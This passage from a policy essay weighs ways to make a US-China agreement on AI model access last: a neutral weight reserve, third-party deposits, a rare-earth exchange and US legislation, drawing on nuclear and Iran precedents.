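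The bank is well protected against a change of government. The IAEA bought the uranium outright, so a new American president could not recall it. An AI equivalent would be a copy of the provider's model kept in a neutral country. A third party would run it for the recipient if the provider cut off access without proving a breach.

A model ages much faster than uranium, however. Suppose the best model is worth 100 when the provider cuts China off, the usefulness of Chinese models keeps doubling every year, and the reserve copy never improves. The table gives what the copy would still add to China's own models, in the same invented units as before:

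| Months after the cut-off | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China four months behind | 21 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China twelve months behind | 50 | 44 | 37 | 21 | 0 |

At today's lag, the reserve would protect China for only a few months. That is long enough to move a hospital's software to a Chinese model, which might be all that some users need, but the reserve would not replace the lost access.

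A greater difficulty is that companies own the models. The bank bought its uranium from the French company Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom, and neither had to reveal how to enrich it. An AI company that placed its weights in a neutral data centre would risk its most valuable secret, and the copy would be a tempting target for intelligence services, including China's. Companies would probably agree to this only for older models, which are less useful to China.

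### Deposits

Money keeps its value better than an AI model does, so each side could deposit money with a third party and lose it if arbitrators decided that side had broken its promise.

The United States and Iran have done something like this. Under the 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran, billions of dollars of frozen Iranian money passed through accounts controlled by Algeria's central bank. The agreement also created a tribunal in The Hague to settle claims between the two countries and their citizens. Iran put $1 billion into an account in the Netherlands to pay successful American claimants, and had to refill it whenever it fell below $500 million. The tribunal outlasted several American presidents, although the two governments had no diplomatic relations. But it was slow, and the United States took until 2016 to settle a claim over $400 million that the Shah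 had paid for weapons before 1979, which it returned with interest.

In the invented figures, a China that made its own chips would be 9 a year better off leaving, even if staying gave it access to models and safety research. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing 90 once is as bad as losing 9 every year, so a Chinese deposit of 90 that paid China interest while it remained a member would close the gap. An American deposit would have to deter a new president from ending China's access. If he would gain 10 a year by ending it, that is worth about 34 over a four-year term. A deposit of 35 would deter him if he minded losing it as much as he valued the gain, but he might mind less because the money would be the taxpayers'.

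Deposits handle company ownership of the models better than a reserve does. The arbitrators could pay China for a lost service whether the president ordered the cut-off or the company stopped selling. China could use the money to pay for a substitute, and the company would not have to give anyone its weights.

The holder of the deposit would have to withstand pressure from Washington, which is difficult. In 2023 the United States let South Korea transfer about $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil money to Qatar, for Iran to spend on food and medicine. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, Washington and Qatar agreed to keep Iran from using it. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China would almost certainly think of both cases before making a large deposit in dollars or euros, and the United States would not accept a deposit in a Chinese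 bank. Keeping gold in a neutral country's vault would avoid the banks, but that country could still come under pressure.

### Benefits that flow both ways

If each side supplies something the other needs, neither has to rely on the other's goodwill. The United States and China already do this with rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, missiles and electronics, most of which China refines.

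In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some car factories abroad soon had to stop work. In late May the United States suspended sales of engine technology for China's new airliner and of software for designing chips. By early July both governments had relented. A larger exchange followed that autumn and lasted into 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how the United States eased its controls on the H200 while China suspended its rare-earth controls until November 2026.

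In an AI agreement, China could keep exporting rare earths while American companies kept their models available to Chinese users. A new American president would still need the magnets made from rare earths, so the exchange would not depend on whether he liked the agreement. Companies that earned money from the exchange would also lobby to keep it. Their lobbying would not guarantee its survival, since Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to sell the H200 and the sales stopped anyway.

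But this kind of leverage fades on both sides. In 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, to reduce the country's dependence on China. China's chip programme is likewise meant to reduce Chinese dependence on the United States. An agreement meant to last ten years could not rest on goods that each side is trying to make for itself.

Linking AI to trade would also expose the agreement to trade disputes. The current tariff truce runs only to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If Beijing cut off rare earths in a dispute over Taiwan, Washington might respond by ending access to American AI models, even though China had kept to every limit on AI.

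### Legislation

A president can drop a political understanding in a day. A law is harder to undo, and the US can join a treaty only with the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. But presidents have left treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the Senate's consent or a new act of Congress, though nobody has tested it in court. A similar law for an AI agreement could bar the government from suspending a member's access until an independent panel had found a breach. It would also have to limit the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used in June.

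The United States and China have tried once before to share a sensitive technology under a legal agreement. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress blocked exports until a president certified China's conduct on nonproliferation, which Bill Clinton did in 1998. In 2007 the American company Westinghouse agreed to supply four reactors and the technology to build more, which Chinese engineers later used to design a larger reactor of their own. In 2018 the Trump administration sharply restricted nuclear exports to China because it feared military use. It could do this while the agreement was still in force because the agreement allowed American companies to trade with China but left every administration free to refuse export licences.

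A law that obliged the provider to deliver would be stronger, but Congress has been moving toward more restrictions on China. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A Chinese law would do little to reassure Washington, because the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts that would have to enforce it.

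Legislation could at least reduce the risk that companies refuse to serve China. Congress could require any developer that trains a frontier model to serve the members of the agreement, just as telephone companies must serve every customer who pays. Anthropic, which does not sell in China, would probably fight such a duty in court. The government could instead buy a fixed amount of use from several developers for some years ahead and pass it on to China, which would then lose only part of the service if one company withdrew. Congress would have to vote on that purchase every year as part of the federal budget, as it did on North Korea's oil.
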